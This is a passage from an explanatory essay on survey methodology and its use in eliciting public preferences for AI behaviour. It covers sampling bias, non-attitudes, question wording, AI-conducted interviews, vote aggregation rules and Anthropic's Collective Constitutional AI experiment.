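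*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) tests whether the *Digest*'s mailing list explains its wrong forecast. It uses a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After weighting the data to match the election result, Lusinchi found that 53.9% of people with a car, a telephone or both had supported Roosevelt. The list overrepresented Landon's supporters, but not by enough to put him ahead.

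The larger problem was who replied. Only about 24% of the ballots came back. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned theirs, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi estimates that if everyone on the list had replied, Roosevelt would have received 56.6%. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error, and non-response for the other 13.7. He thinks people of all incomes who disliked Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to register their anger.

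The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people who remembered receiving a ballot, 64% of whom claimed to have returned it. Lusinchi corrected for this, but had to assume that the correction that worked for people who replied also worked for those who didn't. Peverill Squire, who analyzed the same survey in 1988 without reweighting it, attributed roughly 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Both found that the poll would have predicted the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had replied.

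The magazine had warnings that its 1936 respondents leaned Republican. Runestone Academy, an online textbook publisher, notes that about 51% of them said they had voted Republican in 1932, when only 40% of actual voters had. In 1932 the editors had noticed that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were returning their ballots, and had overridden their figures for those two states. In 1936 they thought their figures for both states were too favorable to Landon, but still predicted that he would carry them.

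An AI developer that emails only its account holders also starts with a skewed list, and the users who most resent the drug warnings have the strongest reason to reply.

### Why more answers do not help

It seems natural to think that 2.3 million ballots must be worth something, even if the selection was poor. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much. Let R be 1 for a person who answers the poll and 0 for one who doesn't, and let G be her opinion, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average opinion among those who answer differs from the average in the whole population by the covariance of R and G divided by the fraction who answer. Writing the covariance in terms of a correlation gives

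error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the fraction of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population (0.5 if a yes-or-no question splits it evenly), and ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, ρ is zero. The equation is exact for any sample, however the pollster obtained it, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

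Suppose 80,000 people answer a question about AI, out of 260 million adults, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is about 0.0003, √((1 − f)/f) is about 57, and the error is 0.005 × 57 × 0.5 = 0.14, or about 14 percentage points. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.35 points. A random sample of only about 12 people would have a typical error, σ/√n, of the same 0.14.

The correlation in this example is realistic. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large 2016 election survey, meaning that they were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The *Digest* did far worse. Its error of 19.6 points is typical of a random sample of six voters.

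A correlation of 0.005 can indicate a large bias when only a small fraction of the public is sampled. In the example with 80,000 answers and an evenly divided public, it means that about 4 in every 10,000 people on the yes side answered, compared with 2.2 in every 10,000 on the no side, so the yes side makes up 64% of the sample. Meng cautions that ρ has a ceiling. In this example the ceiling is about 0.018, which ρ would reach if only people on the yes side answered, so 0.005 is more than a quarter of the maximum.

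Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't help. If the pollster sends twice as many invitations and the two sides keep answering at the same relative rates, 64% of the 160,000 answers will still come from the yes side. The reported margin of error will fall from 0.35 to 0.25 points, so the pollster will be more confident in a figure that is just as wrong. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox". The pollster would do better to spend the money on persuading reluctant people to reply. For the same number of answers, halving ρ quadruples the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate.

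With volunteers, the error can also depend on the size of the population. Under random selection, ρ is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size, so it shrinks as the population grows. Nothing guarantees this with volunteers. If ρ stays at 0.005, 80,000 answers from a country with 2.6 million adults would be off by only 1.4 points, a tenth of the error in a country 100 times as large. A developer that accepts the all-affected principle and extends its claims from its users to humanity therefore can't just present the same volunteers' answers as humanity's.

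The developer also can't measure ρ from its own data, because everyone in the data answered. It needs an outside figure to compare with, such as an election result. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares survey estimates with the official count of Americans who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 a week and was 14 points too high. By the same arithmetic as before, neither did better than a random sample of about 13 people. Some respondents may have misreported their vaccinations, which Meng's equation doesn't cover, but large samples don't prevent that error either. A poll about drug warnings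 has no official count that would reveal an error this large.

### Asking users and asking the public

Two large surveys by Anthropic show how much the choice of population matters. *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews in which a version of Claude asked users about their hopes and worries. The Anthropic Public Record, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), used a questionnaire that the polling company YouGov gave to members of its online panel.

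| | Interviews with users | Anthropic Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | One week in December 2025 | November 1 to December 11, 2025 |
| People who could take part | Anyone with a Claude.ai account | YouGov panel members in the US aged 16 or over |
| Selection | Anthropic invited every account holder, and some accepted | YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, education and race in each state |
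| Respondents | 80,508 | 51,993 |
| Places | 159 countries | 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico |

The interviews covered far more of the world, but unevenly. About 23,000 participants were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total. About 2,000 were in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than a billion inhabitants. Anthropic also acknowledges that the participants were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. People who gave up on the marmalade assistant because it lectured them would be largely missing from such a sample, although they would be among the most useful people to ask about the warnings.

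The Public Record included people who don't use AI at all, and they gave different answers. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it. The figure for all respondents was 64%, so a poll of daily users alone would have underestimated this by 10 points. Worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI differed by the same amount, from 46% among daily users at work to 62% among people who never use it there. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work alongside AI or show them its limits. Whatever the cause, a poll of users will miss the extra worry among people who don't use AI.

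Comparing the two surveys directly would exaggerate the effect of the sample. Only 22% of the interviewed users raised jobs and the economy as a concern, but they had to bring up the subject themselves, while YouGov's respondents chose from a list of 20 possible harms. The comparison within the Public Record is fairer because everyone saw the same list.

On some questions, AI users answer much as the public does. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home. They were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and much less inclined than others to say that AI development should slow down or stop. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents, and their views on eight specific areas of regulation were almost the same as everyone else's. This fits Meng's point that a dataset can be high-quality for one purpose and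 useless for another, because ρ changes with the question. A developer can't tell in advance which questions are safe to ask only users, and weighting can't correct a poll that contains no non-users, because it has no answers from them to count more heavily.

Including the whole public has its own cost, which shows up in the margin of error. For a simple random sample of 51,993 people, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/51,993), or 0.43 points. Anthropic reports 0.6. Most of the difference probably comes from the design, which aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states and about 500 in the smallest, so that each state would have results of its own. To describe the whole country, the analysts then had to count each Californian several times over and each person in Wyoming as a fraction of one. The usual approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would be just as precise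 is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of respondents when all the weights are the same and falls as the weights spread out. In the marmalade poll, it was about 690 for 1,000 answers. The Public Record collected 51,993 answers, and its reported margin of error of 0.6 points implies an effective sample size of about 27,000, so uneven weights reduced the effective sample by nearly half. That is a reasonable tradeoff for getting state-level results, though the smallest states still have wide margins, up to 9.1 points in Wyoming.

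Neither figure includes the error from relying on an online panel. The weights correct for state, age, gender, education and race, but not for comfort with technology, which may be higher among panel members. Leaving the weights aside, if ρ is only 0.0002, Meng's equation gives an error of 0.7 points for a sample of this size, which is more than the reported margin. Opt-in panels can also contain bots that pass for people. Even so, the Public Record is the better evidence of what Americans in general think about AI, because non-users could at least take part. It can't represent non-users outside the US, whom neither survey reached.

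### What "representative" covers

Anthropic calls the Public Record "nationally representative", a common term with no agreed meaning. Some researchers use it for a random sample, and others for any sample that matches the census on a few traits. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, most of them published between 2022 and early 2024, and found that 14 claimed their samples were representative of a nation or matched its census. They concluded that inconsistent use of the term created an "illusion of representation". Another 28 papers either used random sampling or did not report how they sampled, and 10 of the 44 did not report where they found their participants.

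The median sample in the quantitative studies was 607 people. Tahaei and colleagues note that this is in line with a common recommendation of 385 respondents for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The recommendation assumes a random sample, so a researcher can meet it with 607 volunteers without accounting for who volunteered. Eight of the papers recruited through online platforms and crowdsourcing sites such as Prolific, which leave out people with poor internet access.

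Wide geographical coverage can be equally misleading. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whose lives a self-driving car should spare, collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Tahaei and colleagues cite a critique which found that most of the decisions came from North America, Europe and parts of South America, with very few from Africa. They are just as critical of their own pilot survey, which gathered 282 usable responses from one country on each of six continents. They write that they could have advertised it as a study "across six continents", although it was entirely in English and included only about 50 people per country.

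A sample that matches the nation as a whole can still be wrong about the groups within it. Tahaei and colleagues describe British health surveys, all presented as nationally representative, that gave different smoking rates for Bangladeshi women, with 1% in one survey and 6% in another. The results for the European majority showed no such discrepancy. Weighting may not solve this, because questions that a minority finds hostile can drive its members away, and those who remain may not be typical. A developer that looked only at the national total would miss these errors. To find out whether its poll works for the people it most easily misses, it would have to publish each group's number of respondents and margin of error, and accept that it does not yet have an answer for some groups.

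## Whether an answer records a preference

Even if the developer reaches everyone it should and they all reply, it still has to work out what a yes means. Four people might say yes to warnings about "dangers you did not ask about" for different reasons. One has taken a cholesterol drug for years, once fell ill from an interaction, and would give the same answer next month however the question was worded. Another has never thought about it and says yes because "dangers" sounds serious. A third sees the company's logo above the question and guesses that a sensible customer is supposed to approve. The fourth is a nurse who would find the warnings tiresome herself but thinks everybody should get them.

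The four answers express, in order, a settled preference, an opinion formed on the spot, a guess at what the asker wants to hear, and a judgment about what is right for everyone. The patient's yes is a good reason to turn on warnings for her. The nurse's yes supports a general rule but doesn't show how her own assistant should behave. If the developer counts all four as users who want warnings, it will annoy the nurse and learn nothing from the second and third users.

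Some of these problems are avoidable. The developer can ask "for you" and "for everyone" as separate questions, which would show which one the nurse was answering. In *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion*, the social psychologist Floyd Allport criticized early pollsters for phrasing questions in collective terms instead of asking people about their own experience and expectations. The guessing should decrease if someone other than the company asks the question. Opinions formed on the spot are harder to detect, because the people who give them are usually sincere.

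### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence in 1964, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. If the switches were due to people changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers better than the 1956 answers did, because opinions had less time to drift after 1958. Converse found that the 1956 answers predicted them just as well.

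He explained this with what he called a "black and white" model. A share s of the public has a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random each time. If the random answers split evenly, the chance that a person takes the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

however far apart the interviews are. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so on a question that fitted the model exactly, seven people in ten would be guessing. One question did fit almost perfectly. It concerned the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, and Converse had picked it partly because it was so remote from most people's experience. The other questions fitted somewhat less well. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion on the matter before the interviewer asked.

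In Converse's data, opinions were less stable on subjects further from daily life. Views about jobs and race were more stable than views about foreign policy, and party loyalty was the most stable. Answers to polls about AI probably vary in stability in the same way. Many people have had an AI system lecture them and know whether they liked it, but far fewer have considered whether a model should put its developer's instructions ahead of its user's.

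George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati tested for non-attitudes more directly by asking people whether to repeal the nonexistent "1975 Public Affairs Act". According to *Other problems with polls*, about a third of respondents took a position for or against. When Bishop's team offered "no opinion" as a choice, up to 10% still took a position. An AI developer could easily use both methods by always offering "no opinion" and by including a question about an invented feature to see how many people give an opinion on it.

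Even people who do have opinions can be sensitive to a single word. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question. One, as quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other replaced "allow" with "forbid". Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, but CBS News reports that 75% of Americans would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. The explanation given in 1941 was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. People are also more willing to say they would not forbid something than to say they would allow it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser experimented with the same two verbs in the 1970s.

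A majority opposed the speeches in both versions, so majority rule would give the same result, but if two-thirds were required, the measure would pass under one wording and fail under the other. If the effect carries over to unrequested drug warnings, a developer that asks whether to allow them will find less support for them than one that asks whether to forbid them.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

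Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a single explanation for unstable answers and wording effects. They assume that most people are conflicted about most political issues and answer based on whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. They reject the idea that most people have opinions as specific as the questions in a typical survey.

The marmalade maker, for example, may remember a neighbor who went to hospital after mixing medicines, and may also resent being nagged. She says yes if asked just after a news story about drug interactions and no if asked just after closing three pop-ups, and both answers are sincere.

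This account can also produce Converse's numbers. Suppose everyone has ideas on both sides of a question, with 77% of each person's ideas favoring one side, and answers each time from a single idea picked at random. The chance of taking the same side twice is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, which is 13 in 20 again. With only two possible answers, even a third interview would not distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that just under half of people will take the same side all three times.

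If Converse is right, most people a developer polls about a remote subject have no preference to report, whereas if Zaller and Feldman are right, nearly everyone has mixed views. In that second case, the overall percentage still reflects how the arguments balance out across the population, but any one person's answer is a poor guide to what she will want next week. That weakens the earlier case for asking each user about her own settings, at least when the assistant asks once and treats the answer as permanent. It would be better to ask again after she has been getting the warnings for a while, and to make the setting easy to change.

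The overall percentage also has a weakness, because the question helps determine which ideas come to mind. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) used a 1989 pilot survey to compare different ways of framing an issue. Changing the frame changed the pattern of support in two of the four issue areas he examined. He also expected people to answer framed questions more consistently over time than unframed ones, but found only modest evidence for this.

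### Bourdieu's three objections

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw a more basic problem than question wording. In his 1972 lecture *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (Bourdieu, 1973), he said that complaints about unrepresentative samples hardly seemed valid any more. He argued that polls distort opinion even when pollsters do everything correctly, because they rely on three assumptions.

Bourdieu questioned the assumption that everyone can have an opinion by looking at who leaves poll questions unanswered. Women did so more often than men, and the gap grew as the questions became more political. The gap between people with more and less education grew as the questions required more knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether to punish children, social classes hardly differed in how often they didn't answer. Pollsters hide these patterns when they drop non-responses. In one of his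 examples, 20% of people favor the government, 50% oppose it and 30% don't reply. Without the non-responses, those figures become 29% in favor and 71% opposed.

A pollster can answer much of this objection by offering "no opinion" as a choice and publishing how many people pick it. Most people should also be able to answer many questions about an assistant's manners, because these are more like questions about punishing children than questions about economic policy. Bourdieu's warning applies more to questions that need technical knowledge, which educated people will answer and others will skip or guess at.

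Pollsters also assume that all opinions are worth the same. Bourdieu objected that in real politics opinions have force when groups organize behind them. A minister of education acts on telephone calls and visits from people with influence, and would behave quite differently if he followed a poll. Bourdieu thought this was why polls predict elections well but fail in a crisis, when people have to choose between groups. His argument is persuasive as a prediction of how governments and companies behave, but weaker as an objection to counting people equally. An AI company already hears from its large customers, from regulators and from people who complain loudly online. The marmalade maker's husband will not contact the company himself, and a poll is one of the few ways his opinion could reach it.

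The remaining assumption is that everyone agrees on which questions are worth asking. Bourdieu's team searched the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions about education since the mass student protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. The institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools but very rarely whether the curriculum should change. He concluded that the questions reflected the worries of people in power, and he advised asking who can afford a poll.

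This is a serious problem when an AI developer runs the poll, since the developer pays for it, writes the questions and owns the product that the answers are about. It might never ask whether the assistant should remember people's medicines at all. Open questions help, and so does letting participants propose their own criteria, as the CoVal project did. But the developer still chooses the topic and decides which proposals to pursue.

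Bourdieu's conclusion was narrower than his title. He denied that public opinion exists in the form pollsters assume, but said that polls could be useful to social science if researchers took precautions. *Policing Opinions* contrasts his position with the view that public opinion is whatever polls measure. A developer needs to know whether people would give the same answers after thinking again or if the questions were worded differently, but it does not have to settle what public opinion is.

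### What people would think after discussion

Revel and Pénigaud describe ordinary polls as collecting "raw" opinions that nobody has had to justify or examine. Fishkin's deliberative poll is meant to give people a chance to reconsider their opinions. Participants take a survey, talk in small groups, where they can hear arguments they had not considered, and then take a second survey. In polls that Fishkin and his colleagues ran for Texas electricity companies in the 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths.

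A deliberative poll on the marmalade question could tell participants how often grapefruit actually harms people on these drugs, and how many needless warnings the assistant would give for each useful one. They could hear from someone who had fallen ill and from someone who had stopped using the assistant because it gave too many warnings. Their answers would then depend less on that morning's news. This partly addresses Bourdieu's complaint about people who lack the means to form an opinion, but not his complaint about who picks the questions, because participants still choose among options that the organizers set in advance.

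However, most of the public never goes through such a discussion. Suppose 80% of participants end up in favor of warnings, while only 50% of ordinary users want them. Both figures may be accurate, since they measure opinion with and without deliberation. For something users feel directly, such as how often the assistant interrupts, the 50% figure is the better guide to whether they will be content. The 80% figure deserves more weight when the right choice depends on facts that most people don't have, or when it affects people other than the user.

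### Forty words about what AI should be

Deliberation is slow, and participants still have to choose from fixed options. A quicker alternative is to let people write their own answers. PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers, told respondents to imagine that they were instructing a language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics and personality traits it should consistently show. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 of the answers, which averaged 40 words. The median respondent completed the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes.

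One of the researchers compared each answer with a list of about 50 values and recorded whether the person asked for the value, rejected it or was unclear. Truthfulness was the most common value, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Respondents described truthfulness in different ways. Most just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the model to present all sides, while others wanted expert sources, fact-checked or peer-reviewed claims, or the truth even if it was unpopular. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think some of these ideas may be incompatible, and that a single reward model is unlikely to capture them.

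Forty words are weak evidence for that conclusion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the answers "top of mind" and point out that mentioning one value does not mean rejecting the others, since people may leave out what they take for granted. By their count, none of the 1,500 answers mentioned democracy, but that does not show that nobody cares about it. Likewise, a person who called for truthfulness by writing "use only reliable sources" was not asked whether she also wanted to hear all sides, and she might well have said yes.

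The evidence of disagreement is much better where people took opposite sides in their own words:

| | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that seems human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what it says | 106 | 18 | 38 |

Some respondents wanted a model that felt like a real person, while one called the idea "very creepy". Even without a follow-up question, their answers show that they want different things.

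The question also influenced the answers. It gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of situations where a model might behave differently, and respondents often drew that same distinction. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The groups may differ in what they want, or only in what they think to write in a blank text box. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale accept that such differences might disappear if researchers asked about each value directly.

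Reading the answers added further uncertainty. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two people's agreement scored 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "values" in the results therefore depend on who read the answers.

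Despite these weaknesses, the written answers may be a better guide than ratings on some points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined 50 conversations in which PRISM participants chose between replies from language models. Twelve of the replies contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the reply with the most mistakes. Participants were not always aware of the errors, so these choices don't show that people are insincere when they ask for truth. But a developer that trained only on their choices would reward mistakes that the same people had asked it to avoid.

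### How the Anthropic Interviewer works

A human interviewer could have asked what a respondent meant by "truthful". An AI interviewer is a language model that conducts a survey as a conversation and chooses its own follow-up questions. It can ask thousands of people what they mean. Anthropic (2025) described its version, which works in three stages.

In the planning stage, researchers write instructions for Claude with the study's goal, advice on good interviewing and their hypotheses about each group of participants. Claude drafts the questions and a plan for the conversation, and the researchers edit both. In the interviewing stage, Claude interviews each participant by text for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting to the replies. In the analysis stage, a researcher works with Claude to answer the study's questions from the transcripts and select quotations. A separate AI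 tool groups the transcripts into themes and counts how many people raised each one.

Anthropic tested the system on 1,250 people recruited through online work platforms: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. In a questionnaire accompanying the interviews, 86% of the general group said that AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% of that group mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. Among the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI, though concerns about trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of their interviews.

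All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then described moments when the AI made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A questionnaire that asked only whether they wanted control would have recorded unanimous agreement without showing how far their practice differed from what they said they wanted.

Anthropic also compared interview answers with records of Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role in their work as collaboration and 35% as doing tasks for them. In the conversations, 47% of tasks were collaborative and 49% were done for the user. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including differences between the two groups, work people do on a reply after the chat ends, and a tendency to describe one's work as more collaborative than it is. Also, the interview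 figures are shares of people and the conversation figures are shares of tasks, so someone who hands over a third of her tasks can truthfully say that AI is mainly a collaborator. The gap is a reason for caution about self-reports, but it does not measure how wrong they are.

### What the model decides

A pollster who uses a fixed questionnaire sets the wording, order and number of questions before anyone answers. In an AI interview, the model chooses which remarks to follow up, how to phrase the follow-up questions and when to change the subject. It also helps select the planned questions, group statements into themes and choose quotations to represent each theme.

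As a result, the 69% who mentioned stigma are only the people in whose interviews the subject came up. Two people with identical experiences could be counted differently because the model asked only one of them about her colleagues. Such differences largely cancel out over 1,000 interviews if the follow-ups vary at random, but not if they follow a consistent pattern, such as asking for more detail about worries than about satisfactions. Giving the model the researchers' hypotheses makes such a pattern more likely. Anthropic published the transcripts of this test, so outsiders can check for one.

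Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis of PRISM survey answers gives another reason to check. They let a language model build its own list of themes as it read the answers. The themes were useful at first but became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew. When they gave a model a fixed list instead, it agreed with the human coders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but it found more values in the answers than the human coder did. A similar tendency in the analysis of interviews would raise many of the reported percentages.

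Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), three Penn State researchers, object to the whole approach in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*. They were responding to Anthropic's later study of almost 81,000 users, which the company called the largest qualitative study ever done. They argue that the tool collects qualitative data without doing qualitative research, for three reasons. It works from fixed instructions and can't respond to tone or demeanor as a person would. It also lacks what they call positionality, the background and experience an interviewer brings to a conversation. Someone who grew up poor, for instance, may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who also grew up poor. Finally, it can't be reflexive, meaning it can't examine how its own assumptions affected the interview and tell readers about them.

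The complaint about fixed instructions is only partly fair, because the model adapts its questions to what people write. But it can't decide halfway through the study that the researchers are asking about the wrong thing, as a good human interviewer might. Cotter and colleagues' point about reflexivity matters most for polling, and Anthropic could do a good deal to address it. They note that the company did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. Readers who had them could judge how the interviewer's instructions might have affected the answers, even if the model can't reliably explain its own behavior.

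Human interviewers would also have struggled to do this. Holding almost 81,000 conversations of 10 to 15 minutes each, in 70 languages, would have taken roughly 340 to 500 people working full time for a week. The realistic alternative for a study of that size is a questionnaire, which has no positionality either and doesn't allow follow-up questions about what respondents meant.

### Comparing AI interviewers with people and forms

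In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer, with the same questions about politics, and judged the resulting data to be of comparable quality. The study was small and included only students, so it shows that AI interviewing can work, but not that it works for everyone. *MimiTalk* (2025), which presents another AI interviewing system, cites a study of 395 interviews about stock market investing in which AI-assisted interviews reached greater analytical depth than traditional methods. However, a deep transcript is not necessarily accurate, because people can explain at length an opinion they formed a minute earlier.

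The evidence on candor is mixed. *MimiTalk* also cites research in which people answered more frankly through anonymous digital interfaces than to human interviewers, particularly on sensitive subjects, perhaps because they worried less about being judged. Cotter and colleagues expect the opposite, and both may be right about different people. But a user logged in to her account and talking to a company's model about that company's product is hardly anonymous. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which may have changed what they said.

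Interviews also take longer than ticking boxes. Some people welcome the chance to explain themselves, but paid respondents in a hurry may resent it and write as little as possible. Spoken AI interviews add problems such as transcription errors and uneven follow-up questions. Typed interviews avoid the transcription errors but lose tone of voice, so a sarcastic "wonderful" can be mistaken for praise.

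In Anthropic's test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher on a seven-point scale, and 97% gave similar ratings to how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. The participants were paid and were answering the company that had just interviewed them, so these ratings are open to the same doubts as any other poll. Anthropic interviewed each person only once. For a stricter check, it could use Converse's method and interview the same people again after some months, without reminding them of what they had said, and count how many took the same side.

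## How answers become changes in an AI's objectives

Collecting sincere answers about drug warnings from the right people does not by itself change how the assistant behaves. The developer still has to combine the answers into a result and then turn that result into rules or rewards for training. A different choice at either step can reverse the outcome.

### Three ways to count the same votes

Suppose 120 users vote on short statements about warnings. Judging by their votes, 100 of them like an assistant that volunteers information and 20 don't. Statement A is that the assistant should mention every known drug interaction. In the larger group 90 people agree, and in the smaller group 4 do. Statement B is that the assistant should mention only dangerous interactions, and only once. In the larger group 60 people agree, and in the smaller group 12 do.

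By simple majority, A beats B by 78% to 60%. Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, uses a different measure. It estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2)

A scores 91/102 × 5/22 = 0.20, and B scores 61/102 × 13/22 = 0.35, so B wins. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates from very few votes. If only one member of a group has voted, and she agreed, the formula gives that group 2/3 instead of 1.

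*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used a third rule, max-min, which scores a statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group. A further statement, C, that the assistant should ask before it gives a warning, illustrates how this differs from the Polis measure. It gets 80 agreements in the larger group and 10 in the smaller.

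| Statement | Larger group (100) | Smaller group (20) | Majority rule | Polis measure | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mention every interaction | 90 | 4 | **78%** | 0.20 | 20% |
| B: dangerous ones only, once | 60 | 12 | 60% | 0.35 | **60%** |
| C: ask before warning | 80 | 10 | 75% | **0.40** | 50% |

The same 120 people have now chosen three different policies.

Each rule implies a view of fairness. Majority rule gives every person equal weight and ignores groups. That seems fair when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but less so when the same 20 people lose every time. The Polis measure treats support from each group as valuable in itself. One more agreement would raise B's score by 7.7% in the smaller group and 1.6% in the larger, so a member of the smaller group has almost five times as much influence. Konya and colleagues compare max-min to the egalitarian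 idea, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that an arrangement should be judged by how the worst-off fare under it. Here max-min ranks B above C, although B has 20 fewer supporters in the larger group and two more in the smaller.

Polis and max-min both depend on how someone draws the groups. Polis clusters people by how they voted, whereas Konya and colleagues used demographic traits such as age, religion and political party. If people on cholesterol drugs are spread evenly across the groups, neither rule protects them.

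The number of groups matters too. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 on the Polis measure if there are two groups, but 0.33 if there are five. Max-min becomes less reliable with more groups, because the lowest of many estimates is often low by chance. In a group of 20 people, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

All three rules also ignore how strongly people feel. The CoVal project measured this by having people rate criteria from −10 to +10. To combine the ratings, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Each criterion that a participant wrote had only one rater, because participants did not see one another's criteria. If that person rated it 10, it gets a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets the same weight, 5 × 2 = 10. Adding up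 the ratings would have given 10 to the first criterion and 80 to the second.

### From a result to a rule or a reward

When a developer trains a reward model directly on people's choices between replies, the aggregation rule can be hard to notice. Many such methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which gives each reply a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores. If r₁ is the score of a reply with a drug warning and r₂ the score of one without it, then

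probability of preferring the warning = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If 70% of raters prefer a reply with a warning to one without, the scores that fit their choices differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An assistant that always picks the higher-scoring reply will then give the warning every time, including to the 30% who didn't want it, even though no one at the company decided to use majority rule. Engineers usually limit how much training can change a model, which reduces this effect.

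Written rules make the decision easier to see, but someone has to choose the wording. For example, "mention dangerous interactions once" could mean once per conversation or once ever. If the drafter doesn't specify which, the model has to choose an interpretation each time it applies the rule.

### Anthropic's experiment with public principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public votes to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match for race because the recruitment company's tools did not cover it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded much of the public the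 sample was meant to represent.

The participants learned that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot. Using a modified version of Polis, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, and normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

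Moderators reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, and rewrote some statements that they would otherwise have deleted. They sometimes judged relevance by what a chatbot could do. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. As a result, the final principles could not reflect whatever support the idea had.

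The researchers then ranked the remaining statements by the Polis measure, using two opinion groups that the software had found in the votes. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64. The data had no natural cutoff, so the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, found 95, and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They expected training to work better with a document of similar length and density.

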